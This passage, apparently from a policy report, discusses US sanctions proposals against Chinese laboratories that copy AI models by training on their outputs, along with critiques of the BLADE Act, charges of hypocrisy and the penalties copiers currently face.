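Officials could use the volume, timing and coordination of requests to infer that someone meant to copy a model, though heavy legitimate use can look similar. The Commerce Department could not publish a provider's confidential evidence without the provider's permission, so a company placed on a sanctions list might never see the main evidence against it.

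### The dispute over sanctions

Just Security argues that account bans do not change the incentives of laboratories that copy models. It recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning particular executives and proxy operators, and blocking whole companies only if the copying continues. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it. This gradual approach gives a laboratory a reason to stop, whereas the BLADE Act would place a company on the Entity List and fully block it at the same time.

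Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but objects that it bases federal sanctions on private terms of use, which differ between providers and change often. Maldonado would instead limit sanctions to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence, and protect academic research and security testing. The amended bill would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes, so it would lose little of its reach. The BLADE Act, introduced after the House bill, has the same weakness over terms of use.

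Sanctions could also burden people who have copied nothing. Placing a company on the Entity List restricts exports to it but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. A full block would prohibit paying the company for access or support. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, which a block would make unlawful without government permission. Downloading free weights might fall under an exemption for information, but whether that exemption covers models is unsettled.

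Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that American developers may train on answers from Chinese open models but not from GPT or Claude. Thinking Machines, for example, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. Sequoia, a venture-capital firm whose start-ups could benefit, proposes that American laboratories sell supervised training rights to approved companies. This would help lawful developers but do little to deter a laboratory that cannot qualify.

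Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Just Security replies that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government's security interest does not depend on the laboratories' innocence. This reply justifies acting against account fraud and military use, but it does much less to justify a rule that punishes foreigners merely for training on text they have bought.

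Chinese responses focus on this double standard. After the April memorandum, a Chinese spokesman called on the United States to "stop suppressing China's technological development", as PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reported. Fudan University adds that American academics trained Alpaca and Vicuna on output from OpenAI's models without prompting talk of theft. Its other example, the American company Anysphere building its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, is weaker because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use.

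### What a copier can expect

As of early December 2026, the usual penalty for copying a model through its answers was still losing the account. An American company could also face a lawsuit, but the hiQ judgment suggests the damages might be modest unless the provider could prove lost sales.

A large Chinese laboratory faces a small chance of a much heavier penalty. Even being put on the Entity List may not stop it from distilling models. The United States listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic accuses the company of distilling Claude about 17 months later. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST has since rated one of Zhipu's models the most capable open model at hacking.

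Blocking sanctions would hurt more, because anyone who deliberately broke them could face up to 20 years in an American prison. They would threaten Alibaba, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has many foreign customers, far more than a small laboratory that sells mainly in China.
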